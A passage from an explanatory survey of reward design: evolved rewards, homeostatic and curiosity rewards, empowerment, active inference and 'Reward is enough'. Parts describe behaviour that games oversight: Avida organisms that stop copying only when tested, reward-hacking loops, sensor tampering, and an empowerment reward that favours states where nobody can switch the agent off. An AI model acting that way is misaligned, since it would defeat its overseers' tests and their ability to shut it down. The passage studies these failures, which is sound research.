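Learning again did better than evolution, which on its own did worse than moving at random. But the results are less favourable to evolved rewards than the top row suggests, because creatures that only learned achieved nearly two thirds of the full system's gain over fixed random weights, even though selection had never tuned their evaluation networks. The form of the networks also mattered more than evolution did. When the researchers replaced them with short lists of if-then rules, creatures that only learned survived for 1,149.1 steps on average,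 longer than neural creatures that both learned and evolved.

Evolution had little time to work in those trials, but Ackley and Littman's longest runs lasted more than three million steps, and in these the role of the inherited goals changed. In early generations, the genes for rating nearby food as good hardly varied across the population, while the genes for the starting action weights varied more, as one would expect if creatures needed the right goal to learn to eat. Later the pattern reversed, because creatures were born with a tendency to approach food and no longer had to learn it. Ackley and Littman interpreted the change as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that individuals once had to learn gradually becomes innate. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

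Ackley and Littman also described an effect they called shielding, in which good innate behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. Survival depends on what a creature does, so a faulty reward doesn't reduce its chance of surviving as long as its innate behaviour is right. Mutations can then accumulate in the evaluation network until it no longer rewards behaviour that helps the creature survive. If the world changed and the creatures had to learn again, they would presumably learn the wrong things.

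According to *Out of Control*, Ackley also tried to improve the evolved creatures by hand, editing their genes so that they would use resources they had left unused. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations. This anecdote has no published figures to support it, but it suggests that even the person who built a simulated world can misjudge what will persist in it.

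### Rewards that change from mother to offspring

Ackley and Littman's creatures passed on only the genes they were born with. In a separate experiment with about a million individuals, the researchers let individuals also pass on improvements made during their lives, as the naturalist Lamarck believed animals do. This produced solutions almost twice as good on the complicated problems the researchers tried.

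Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, uses this kind of inheritance for the reward function itself. The creatures, called Ents, live for up to 200 seconds in a three-dimensional world with simulated physics, and choose actions every 0.02 seconds. Light feeds the plants, and the Ents eat plants, processed fruit and one another. Two Ents can mate by touching when at least one of them is ready to be a mother. An Ent's reward at each step is

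R = θ_food f + θ_offspring b + θ_pain p + θ₁ΔC₁ + θ₂ΔC₂ + θ₃ΔC₃ + θ₄ΔC₄,

where f is the mass of food it has eaten, b is the number of offspring it has produced, p is the pain from injury or early death, and each ΔC is a change in its holdings of one of four things it can exchange. The fourth of these is coins. Each coefficient θ determines how much its part of the reward counts.

The method is called RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. When a mother gives birth, the program compares the reward she has received from each source except pain with the expected total for her age, which she inherited. Suppose her coin coefficient is 0.30 and the expected total from coins is 6. If she has received 7, her offspring might inherit a coefficient of 0.31 and a slightly higher expectation. If she has received 5, they might inherit 0.29 and a lower one.

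This calculation does not depend on whether the coins did her any good, which matters only through its effect on births. If collecting coins takes so much time that Ents eat and breed less, those that collect few coins produce most of the next generation, and the average coefficient falls.

All the Ents share one policy, which the program trains on their combined experience. An individual's coefficients therefore affect behaviour only by changing what the whole population learns. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

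### The coin test

Coins are useless to Ents, but Bailey initially rewarded collecting them. When the policy was fixed, adding up to 30 coins every 10 seconds did not affect a population's survival. At 50 or more, the Ents spent so much time collecting coins that the population always collapsed. In the main test, the supply started at 10 coins every 10 seconds and rose steadily, reaching 107 after 10,000 seconds in the slow version and 150 in the fast one.

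| What could change during the test | Populations that survived, slow rise | Populations that survived, fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, rewards and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

In the surviving populations, the coin coefficient fell from 0.3 to about 0.03, while the coefficients for food and offspring stayed close to their starting values. Continued learning with fixed rewards only delayed the collapse, from about 6,200 seconds to about 10,000 in the slow version.

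Bailey points out that Ents could have earned more under the original reward function by collecting fewer coins, since they would have lived longer, eaten more and had more offspring. The function was therefore not fatal in itself, but the Ents died out before they discovered this strategy. The changing rewards helped in much the same way as the best reward functions found by Singh and colleagues, which made up for the limits of a particular learner.

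When genes could change as well, every population died under the fast rise, but most survived under the slow rise. Bailey describes populations of smaller, shorter-lived Ents that began breeding at a much lower body mass. These grew into the largest populations in the study and eventually collected coins about as fast as new ones arrived, which would have been a failure if the goal had been for the Ents to give up coins.

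An Ent's coefficient could also rise through a feedback loop. The program adds up reward, not coins, so an Ent with a higher coefficient gets more reward from the same number of coins. It is then more likely to exceed its expectation, which raises the coefficient again. Bailey looked for this kind of reward hacking in populations with a constant supply of coins and found no systematic rise in the coefficients. The demands of survival may have prevented one, but Bailey leaves open whether they would do so in a more complex world.

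### What the designers still chose

Bailey's other experiments changed what a coin did to the Ent that picked it up. Coins that acted as "vitamins" gave the Ent energy and made it more likely to become ready to breed. All 12 populations survived, and the coin coefficient rose to its maximum of 1. The food coefficient fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, as the Ents came to rely on vitamins instead of food. Coins that acted as a weak "poison" and arrived slowly had the opposite effects, and the coin coefficient fell to 0.01 in the 9 of 12 populations that survived. None of the 12 populations survived a stronger poison that arrived faster.

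The Ents and their starting rewards were the same each time. Bailey chose a few numbers for energy and breeding, and these determined whether the Ents ended up with a high reward for coins or almost none. Someone who wanted Ents to collect coins could therefore make coins nourishing, without changing the reward function. People can specify a goal through the physics of a simulated world, much as they specified it in the Pong experiment through a rule for selecting rewards.

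Bailey also made more direct choices. He picked the starting genes and coefficients by trial and error, then trained the Ents on those fixed rewards, restarting the world whenever a population died out, until one could sustain itself. He also wrote the list of things that could be rewarding. When he introduced vitamins to Ents that had never seen a coin, the coefficient rose from 0.001 to 1, but only because the formula already had a term for coins, since RULE cannot add new terms.

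Bailey writes that the Ents adjusted their rewards "without being explicitly encouraged to survive". This is true of the population, since no Ent received a reward for the population's survival. But each Ent lost 1 point for dying early, and this penalty was the only part of the reward function that RULE could not change.

Ackley and Littman left more to selection, because their evaluation network could in principle assign a value to anything the creatures sensed. But they still decided what the creatures could sense, how the creatures could move, what used energy, and what killed them.

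Researchers can also build evolutionary ideas directly into the reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, reward each agent for its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they share. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other agent's by b, the helper's reward changes by hb − c, so helping is worthwhile when hb is greater than c. Their agents cooperated under roughly this condition, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. But the researchers wrote the concern for relatives into the reward, so the experiment does not show it emerging from survival.

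### Survival as a minimum

Unlike most objectives, survival does not have to be maximized. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) describe it as a minimal criterion, which a creature either meets or does not. They argue that creatures that meet it in different ways cannot be ranked overall, and that there is no fact, for example, about whether grass is better than a grasshopper.

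They also argue that an ordinary reward cannot always express such a limit. Suppose a forager finds 10 units of food a day in the open, with a 4 percent risk of death, and 2 units under cover with no risk. If its average risk must not exceed 2 percent, it should toss a coin each morning to decide whether to go out, which gives it 6 units a day on average. Under any single reward function, however, going out has one expected value and staying under cover has another. Tossing a coin gives the average of the two, which is never more than the larger, so no reward makes the coin toss better than both alternatives.

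In a crowded world, creatures must compete to survive. When some leave more offspring, those offspring take food and space from the others, so a way of life that was good enough for one generation may not be for the next.

Even so, many different reward functions can keep a population alive. Shielding is an extreme case, since the creatures' reward functions could deteriorate without harming them. Selection by survival eliminates fatal reward functions, but which of the others evolve depends largely on chance and history.

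### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

People might hope to select creatures mainly by survival and add a test that removes unwanted ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers, describes how Charles Ofria tried something similar in Avida, a system in which small computer programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves with occasional mutations.

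Organisms in Avida can run faster, and so copy themselves faster, by performing certain calculations. Ofria wanted to study mutations without this effect, so he tried to stop them from speeding up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

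Copying rates stayed level and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants stopped copying when they received them. These mutants passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment, but the rates still rose. Organisms now performed the helpful calculations only some of the time, at random. One that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates within the main population and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

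Ofria's test removed organisms that copied quickly while he was measuring them, and competition favoured those that copied quickly the rest of the time. A mutation that made organisms copy slowly only during the test was bound to spread once it appeared. The organisms did not have to represent the test or intend to deceive anyone. The final fix worked because it measured the organisms where they were competing.

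### Where the regress ends

A designer's choices may shape a simulated creature's rewards. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution does not fully explain why a real animal's rewards are its own. Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Theories of bodily need trace reward to set points, such as the body temperature an animal has to maintain, and attribute the set points to evolution. But evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves, so it cannot explain where the first such organisms came from.

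They write that an agent whose engineer supplied its reward has only "borrowed" standards of success. Giving it a reward for curiosity does not help, since this replaces one human-designed objective with another. To end this regress, they look for something that produces its own standard by keeping itself in existence.

An organised system does not necessarily preserve itself. A candle flame, for example, is an organised flow of energy, but it consumes the wax it depends on and goes out. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that an autogen, a hypothetical system that couples two chemical processes, could preserve itself. In one process, molecules speed up one another's production. In the other, molecules produced by the first process assemble into a container around it. The container keeps the reaction from continuing unchecked, and if the container breaks, the reaction resumes and rebuilds it. The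 autogen can therefore succeed or fail at persisting even if nobody outside it has set that as a goal.

Hamidi and Deacon call this kind of self-maintenance necessary for agency, but they do not claim it is sufficient to explain human agency. They also acknowledge they have not shown how it could start an evolutionary process in a brain. The autogen is better supported as an account of what it would take for a standard to be an organism's own than as an explanation of animals' rewards.

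By this account, the simulated creatures' rewards are still not their own. An Ent's energy is a number that Bailey's program reduces, and its death is an instruction that removes it from the world. Real organisms did not choose the laws of physics either, but their own activity builds and repairs their bodies, whereas the program does that for an Ent. Ackley and Littman's creatures did have rewards of their own in a weaker sense, which concerns only where the rewards came from. Nobody wrote the evolved weights, and no outside signal replaced them during a creature's life.

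### Whether such rewards would suit people

An agent that produced all its own standards would not be any more useful or considerate as a result. Hamidi and Deacon write that a self-maintaining unit "answers to nothing further than the second law", the physical law by which order tends to break down. That description fits a bacterium that causes disease as well as one that ferments milk. In Tierra, another world of self-copying programs, parasites evolved that lacked the code for copying themselves and ran their neighbours' code instead.

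People can make survival depend on something they value, as farmers do when they choose which animals to breed. But this brings back a human criterion, which is hard to get right. Bailey suggests applying RULE to other populations that compete for limited resources, such as firms, with money in place of energy and bankruptcy in place of death. He also mentions people who make content for social media, with audience size in place of reproduction. Whatever attracts an audience would spread in that population, but audience size is only a proxy for whether the work is worth seeing.

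Inspecting the evolved rewards might not reveal the problem. Bailey imagines a population of Ents in which the reward for eating rises to its maximum while all the others fall. That reward might have spread because a population that eats so much crowds out a rival species, in which case the advantage is space. Someone who read only the reward coefficients would wrongly conclude that food mattered most to the Ents' survival, and might predict their behaviour badly once the rival had gone.

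## Bodily needs, surprise and influence as rewards

Selection by survival takes many lifetimes to shape a reward. An agent can have a reward much sooner if it calculates one from the state of its own body, the errors in its predictions, or its influence over what it observes next. These signals are available in many environments, whether or not anyone has described a task. A person still has to write the formula, but only once, which would partly solve Mathewson's problem of needing a new reward function for every environment.

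### Hunger and temperature

An animal's body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to their set points, which biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward. They define an animal's drive as the distance between the current state of its body and its set points:

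D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the quantities the body regulates, and h₁\*, h₂\* and so on are their set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal regulates only its energy (in meals) and temperature (in degrees). The table shows what one meal is worth to the animal.

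| Meals short of the set point | Degrees below the set point | Reward for one meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 18.36 − 16.49 = 1.87 |

The same meal earns less as the animal fills up, and eating on a full stomach is a punishment because it takes the body past its set point. This follows from making n larger than m. If they were equal, each meal would earn a merely hungry animal the same reward until it was full. Making m larger than 1 has another effect, which is that one need reduces the reward for meeting another. The animal in the last row would earn 5.63 for warming up by one degree, so it should do that before eating. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar patterns in real animals. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, for example, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. (Whether one number can really stand for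 several needs is a separate dispute.)

Because the reward is a difference between two states, it behaves like the shaping bonus for the cleaning robot. Without discounting, the total depends only on where the body starts and ends. An animal whose drive falls from 9 to 0 in one step earns 9, and so does one whose drive rises from 9 to 16 and then to 25 before falling to 0. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 9 but the second earns only 5.15. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any γ below 1, the path to the set points that earns the most discounted reward also has the smallest discounted sum of drives. They suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

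Combining this reward with learning also explains how animals prepare for needs they do not yet have. In one experiment, rats received a signal before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early kept it closer to its set point over the following day.

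The reward can still be wrong, because the brain has to evaluate a meal before it is digested. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the effect of food from taste and smell. That would explain why thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. It would also explain why animals seek saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. Taste is a proxy for nutrition, and animals can get the taste from saccharin without the nutrition, much as the boat in CoastRunners could score points without finishing the race.

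To model overeating, they add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point, adding the bonus to a meal of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A simulated agent with this bonus kept its energy permanently above the original set point. Because they added the bonus to fit findings about the brain, it describes overeating but does not explain it.

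More recent work, including *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, gives rewards of this kind to agents that use deep learning. The theory leaves an animal's set points to evolution, but an engineer has to choose a machine's, along with the quantities to regulate and the exponents. A cleaning robot with set points for battery charge and motor temperature would learn to keep both near those points, which it could do without cleaning anything.

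### Rewarding prediction errors

Keramati and Gutkin's theory applies only where the body regulates something, and they leave the rewards of novelty as a challenge for later work. Researchers usually model those rewards as curiosity. The agent learns to predict what will happen after each of its actions, and its reward is the size of its error:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

where xₜ is what the agent observes at step t, aₜ is its action, f is its learned prediction, and φ turns the next observation into a shorter list of features. The error is large in unfamiliar places and falls as the agent learns, so it has a reason to move on.

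Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that the game had ended. The researchers withheld the end-of-game signal because in a game like Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to produce a high score.

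The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games with one choice of features and in 70 percent with another. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. In two-player Pong, curious agents controlled both paddles, and their rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. Death was unattractive in many games because it returned the agent to the start, which it could already predict well.

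These results are good evidence that one formula can produce skilled behaviour in many environments. But people designed these games to keep players interested by showing them new things as they improve. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is why curious agents so often score well. In Breakout, for instance, breaking bricks in succession earns points and also produces more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict. In games where exploring had little to do with the score, a curious agent could score lower than one playing at random.

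Curiosity was also useful alongside a task reward. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent that received 1 for reaching the last room and 0 otherwise never found it. With curiosity added, agents typically learned to reach it every time. Designers who combine the two rewards have to choose how much weight to give curiosity and which features the agent should predict. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors.

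### The noisy television

An agent that seeks prediction errors can get stuck on something nobody could predict. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. The error in a new corridor might start at 1 and halve on each visit, to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125. From the fourth visit onwards, the screen gives the agent more reward than the corridor.

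Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in the games, so they created it by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the last room consistently. The researchers point out that anything the agent's model is too weak to predict, or that depends on something the agent cannot see, has the same effect.

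In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward and also a replacement for it, which rewards the agent for reducing its errors, according to the history in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). In the example, the agent now earns 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in the corridor as its errors fall, and nothing at the screen, because watching it never improves the prediction.

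That improvement is hard to measure from a single observation. Suppose the agent's prediction for the screen moves from 0.6 to 0.5, which slightly lowers its average error, from 0.26 to 0.25. If the screen next shows 1, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the agent loses 0.09 even though its prediction has improved. If the screen shows 0, the agent gains 0.11. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid relying on a single observation by training a second network to estimate the error the earlier model would have made on average. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, subtracts the current error from that estimate.

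They compared it with several other methods in Mountain Car, a simple driving environment. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | What it rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Falling prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
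| Ensemble | Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse dynamics curiosity | Error on features linked to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| AMA | Error minus an estimate of the noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise reduced exploration the least for learning progress, but without noise this method explored less than the best ones. Its lead over the ensemble under noise is small compared with the variation between runs. In a three-room maze, learning progress explored the most in both noisy versions, while another method explored slightly more in the version without noise. The inverse dynamics method, one of the two that Burda and colleagues relied on most, ignores much of what the agent cannot affect, but this offers little protection when the agent can produce the noise itself.

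Even a perfect measure of progress would reward learning about things that do not matter. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the curse of curiosity, because the world contains so much to learn that an agent could spend its whole life gathering irrelevant information. It borrows an example from the decision theorist Ronald Howard. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper were equally probable, learning that either had happened would give you the same amount of information. An agent therefore needs something other than the amount of information to determine which event is important.

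### Curiosity in language models

Recent methods for training language models often reward surprising responses. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for responses with high perplexity, meaning responses made up of words to which the model had assigned low probabilities. An unlimited bonus could teach the model to produce strange, low-quality answers, so the method limits it to a fraction of the task reward and reduces its influence as training goes on. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) applies a similar bonus when a model generates its own reward by checking how consistently its lines of reasoning support an answer. This bonus is meant to keep the answers varied enough to compare.

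In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling this curiosity. A model that earns a bonus for an unusual answer has learned nothing about how the world responds to its actions. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions, chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn, and keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context. They acknowledge that a language model's predictions can improve as observations build up in its context, but say this alone does not lead it to seek informative ones. They propose offering an agent actions that are about equally useful for its task, then checking whether it prefers the more informative one and stops preferring it when the curiosity signal is switched off.

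The distinction matters because the two kinds of bonus can fail in different ways. A bonus for unusual answers can lead an agent to produce nonsense without ever interacting with the environment, while a bonus for prediction error can lead it to keep watching noise.

Some systems come closer to what Amayuelas and colleagues want. WorldLLM keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it acts. It did best with a reward for prediction error and worse with a reward for learning progress, because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery measures how much an experiment on real data changes a language model's belief in a hypothesis, and uses the size of that change to guide its search for further hypotheses, but people chose the data sets. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses curiosity more modestly, to prompt an agent operating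 a phone to look up an unfamiliar app when it is unsure how the app works.

### Influence over what happens next

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different general signal in 2005, which they called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is a term from communication theory for the most information that a channel can carry. In this case, the agent's actions are the message, the environment is the channel, and the later observation is what arrives at the other end:

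E(s) = max I(A; O | s), over all ways of choosing actions,

where s is the agent's current situation, A is a sequence of actions and O is the observation after the last of them. The quantity I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much O reveals about A. It is high, as *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains, when the actions are varied but remain reliably tied to what the agent observes.

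Suppose an agent looks three moves ahead. In a cupboard, those moves can take it to either of two places that it can tell apart, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In a nearby hall, they can take it to any of eight such places, so its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An agent with empowerment as its reward will go to the hall. If a moving floor in the hall carries the agent to a random place whatever it does, its empowerment there is 0, and it should stay in the cupboard. Its empowerment in the hall is also 0 if the hall is too dark for it to tell the eight places apart, because empowerment only counts influence that the agent can observe.

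This makes empowerment much less vulnerable to the noisy television, because a picture that changes at random carries little information about what the agent did. But trivial control can still attract the agent. If the cupboard contains a keypad on which three presses can enter any of 1,000 codes, and each code lights up a different pattern, the agent's empowerment there rises to almost 10 bits.

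Designers also have to choose how far ahead the agent looks and which observations count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the second choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that the agent tries to control. It also notes that the formula for one agent does not directly apply to several agents that affect one another. Exact channel capacity takes a lot of computation, so in practice agents often have to use an approximation, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out.

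An agent could also raise its empowerment by interfering with its sensors. If it can write anything into the memory that stores its observations, it can control those observations perfectly without affecting the world. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) therefore counts only control exerted through changes in the environment. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has, which can differ when its model of the world is wrong. A reward based on the control it believes it has could reward the agent for overconfidence.

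For an agent with real influence, the more serious worry is that this reward favours situations in which nobody can switch the agent off, because a switched-off agent has an empowerment of 0. Rewarding a machine for a person's empowerment instead of its own would address part of this problem. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates how much a person can influence the future while a robot acts alongside them, and stresses that the calculation does not include the person's goals. If someone wants one particular door open, a robot could open three others and raise their empowerment without helping them.

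Researchers have also used empowerment to evaluate agents rather than train them. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it from records of what the agents did and observed, and treats it as a proxy for general capability. The argument is that if rewards are spread evenly over possible outcomes, an agent with more influence over the future will collect more of them on average. But what people want is not spread evenly, so the same influence can be very useful or very harmful.

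None of these signals depends much on a task, as the cleaning robot shows. If its reward is curiosity, it might tip out dust because how the dust scatters is hard to predict. If its reward is empowerment, it might prefer a full dust bag to an empty one because it can then choose where to put the dust.

### Minimising surprise

Some researchers think agents should avoid surprise rather than seek it. In Karl Friston's free-energy principle, the surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of that kind of organism being in that state. If a species spends 90 percent of its time at a normal temperature and 0.1 percent at a dangerously low one, the normal temperature has a surprise of 0.11 and the low one 6.9. Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive, as they define it, is the same quantity, so an animal that stays close to its set points also minimises surprise.

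Active inference applies this idea to action. The agent has a model of the world that includes the outcomes it expects for itself, and it acts to make those outcomes happen. Since surprise is hard to calculate, the agent minimises free energy, an upper bound on surprise.

A familiar objection is that such an agent should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing in it would be surprising. According to *The Problems with Prediction*, the difficulty is to specify the kind of environment an organism acts to occupy while ruling out the dark room. Defenders can reply that an animal expects to eat, so a room without food soon becomes very surprising. Active inference also gives the agent a reason to explore, because its planning objective rewards gaining information as well as reaching preferred outcomes. The 2026 paper *Active Inference* argues that this exploration also increases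 an agent's empowerment, without making empowerment a separate objective.

David Silver and colleagues raise a different objection in *Reward is enough*. According to tkukurin's reading notes on the article, also titled *Reward is enough*, minimising surprise cannot be directed towards specific goals. For example, telling an agent to avoid surprise does not tell it to play chess in one environment or fold laundry in another.

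*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) replies that the agent's model contains prior preferences, which are probabilities describing what the agent expects to happen to an agent like itself. Someone who wants the agent to play chess can give it a strong expectation of winning. On this account, reinforcement learning is a special case in which the agent has a precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and only vague preferences about everything else. *Active inference* (2019) adds that one can read any reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference, and the logarithm of any prior preference as a reward function.

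The two approaches still differ in how they use the preference. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution is coffee on 70 percent of mornings and tea on 30 percent. If its reward is the logarithm of the preference, coffee earns ln 0.7 = −0.36 and tea earns ln 0.3 = −1.20, so the agent should always choose coffee. If it tries to match the distribution instead, it should have tea on 30 percent of mornings. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes matching as an advantage, because a distribution can express several acceptable outcomes that an ordinary reward handles badly. The forager that should toss a coin each morning has a similar goal.

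Writing down what a surprise-minimising agent should expect answers the objection that nobody can direct it, but this is as hard as writing a reward. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that researchers have given "hardly any attention" to how to specify these expectations, known as prior preferences. Many who apply active inference to standard reinforcement learning environments treat the environment's existing reward as the preferred observation, so the agent still depends on the original reward function.

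Torresan and colleagues compared four ways a designer could specify the preferences of an agent crossing a small grid. The preference for the goal was either absolute or graded, with or without intermediate goals along the route. Although all the agents minimised the same kind of quantity, those with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment.

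*Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) observes that most preferences are neither simple nor easy to design, partly because an agent needs different ones for the near and distant future. It proposes learning them from demonstrations by an expert that already achieves the goal. The designer then doesn't have to write the preferences by hand, as long as someone can recognise an expert worth copying.

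## Simple rewards in rich environments

With fitness functions, simulated worlds and prior preferences, somebody still has to make a choice about the reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that this choice hardly matters if the only aim is to produce an intelligent agent. In their view, an agent in a rich enough environment would need perception, memory, language and social skill to maximise almost any simple reward, so it would become intelligent whichever one it had. The choice still matters to someone who wants the agent to do something in particular.

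### From one reward to many abilities

Researchers have often given each ability an objective of its own. A program might learn to see by labelling objects in pictures, for example, and learn to handle language by parsing sentences. According to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, intelligence and all its abilities are instead ways of maximising a single reward. The argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and a reward can represent a goal.
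2. The natural world is so complex that doing well at almost any goal in it takes many abilities.
3. An agent that maximises its reward in such a world must therefore have those abilities, because without them it would collect less.
4. Many different rewards demand much the same abilities, so nobody has to choose the reward carefully.
5. An agent that learns by trial and error could, with a good enough learning method, come close to maximising its reward.

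A squirrel shows how one goal can require many abilities. Suppose it is rewarded for being less hungry, perhaps as Keramati and Gutkin describe. To do well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them on branches and in snow, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and bluff so that other animals do not steal them. A squirrel rewarded for living longer, feeling less pain or having more offspring would need most of the same abilities.

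The case for step 4 rests on the example of an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent would have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand the tides. To collect more, it could quarry and shape new pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or build a company.

Step 3 is nearly true by definition, since an agent that lacks a useful ability is not maximising its reward. The other steps could be false. Step 2 depends on the environment, as the cleaning robot with three units of dust shows, because it can get the maximum reward with almost no intelligence. Step 5 is a conjecture, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments.

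"Reward is enough" also explains the choice of reward over other general objectives. Learning to predict observations does not tell an agent what to do. Imitating people may limit an agent to what people already do, just as a large set of squirrel recordings is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for a reward can discover something nobody has demonstrated.

This hypothesis is easy to confuse with Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which says that maximising the expected total of a single reward signal can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) treats the older hypothesis as part of the foundation for the newer one, but either could be true without the other. Collecting pebbles might still produce intelligence even if some human goals cannot be expressed as a reward. The older hypothesis could also be true while an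 agent in an empty room fails to become intelligent, because it has nothing there to learn about.

### AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program from 2017 that learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Computer Go researchers had long worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, for winning or losing. By playing against itself, it discovered new openings, learned how fights in different parts of the board affect one another, and learned to play safe when ahead, all without separate rewards for these skills.

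The same method then produced different abilities in chess, such as keeping the king safe. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while searching 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong at these games. Programmers had previously relied on techniques specific to each game.

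AlphaZero is good evidence that a reward for the final result can produce abilities that nobody rewarded directly. It is weaker evidence about rich environments, since even Silver and colleagues call Go a simple one. It also isn't evidence about badly chosen rewards, because AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, which is what its developers wanted.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tried a simple reward in a world with simulated physics. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 percent of them the seekers could not move and nobody received any reward. After that, each step gave the following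 rewards:

| Situation | Each hider | Each seeker |
|---|---|---|
| No seeker can see any hider | +1 | −1 |
| A seeker can see at least one hider | −1 | +1 |

Agents also received −10 for going too far outside the play area, a square 18 metres across. The reward did not depend on what they did with the boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both:

| Strategy | When the agents learned it |
|---|---|
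| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders lock boxes together to make a shelter | After about 25 million games |
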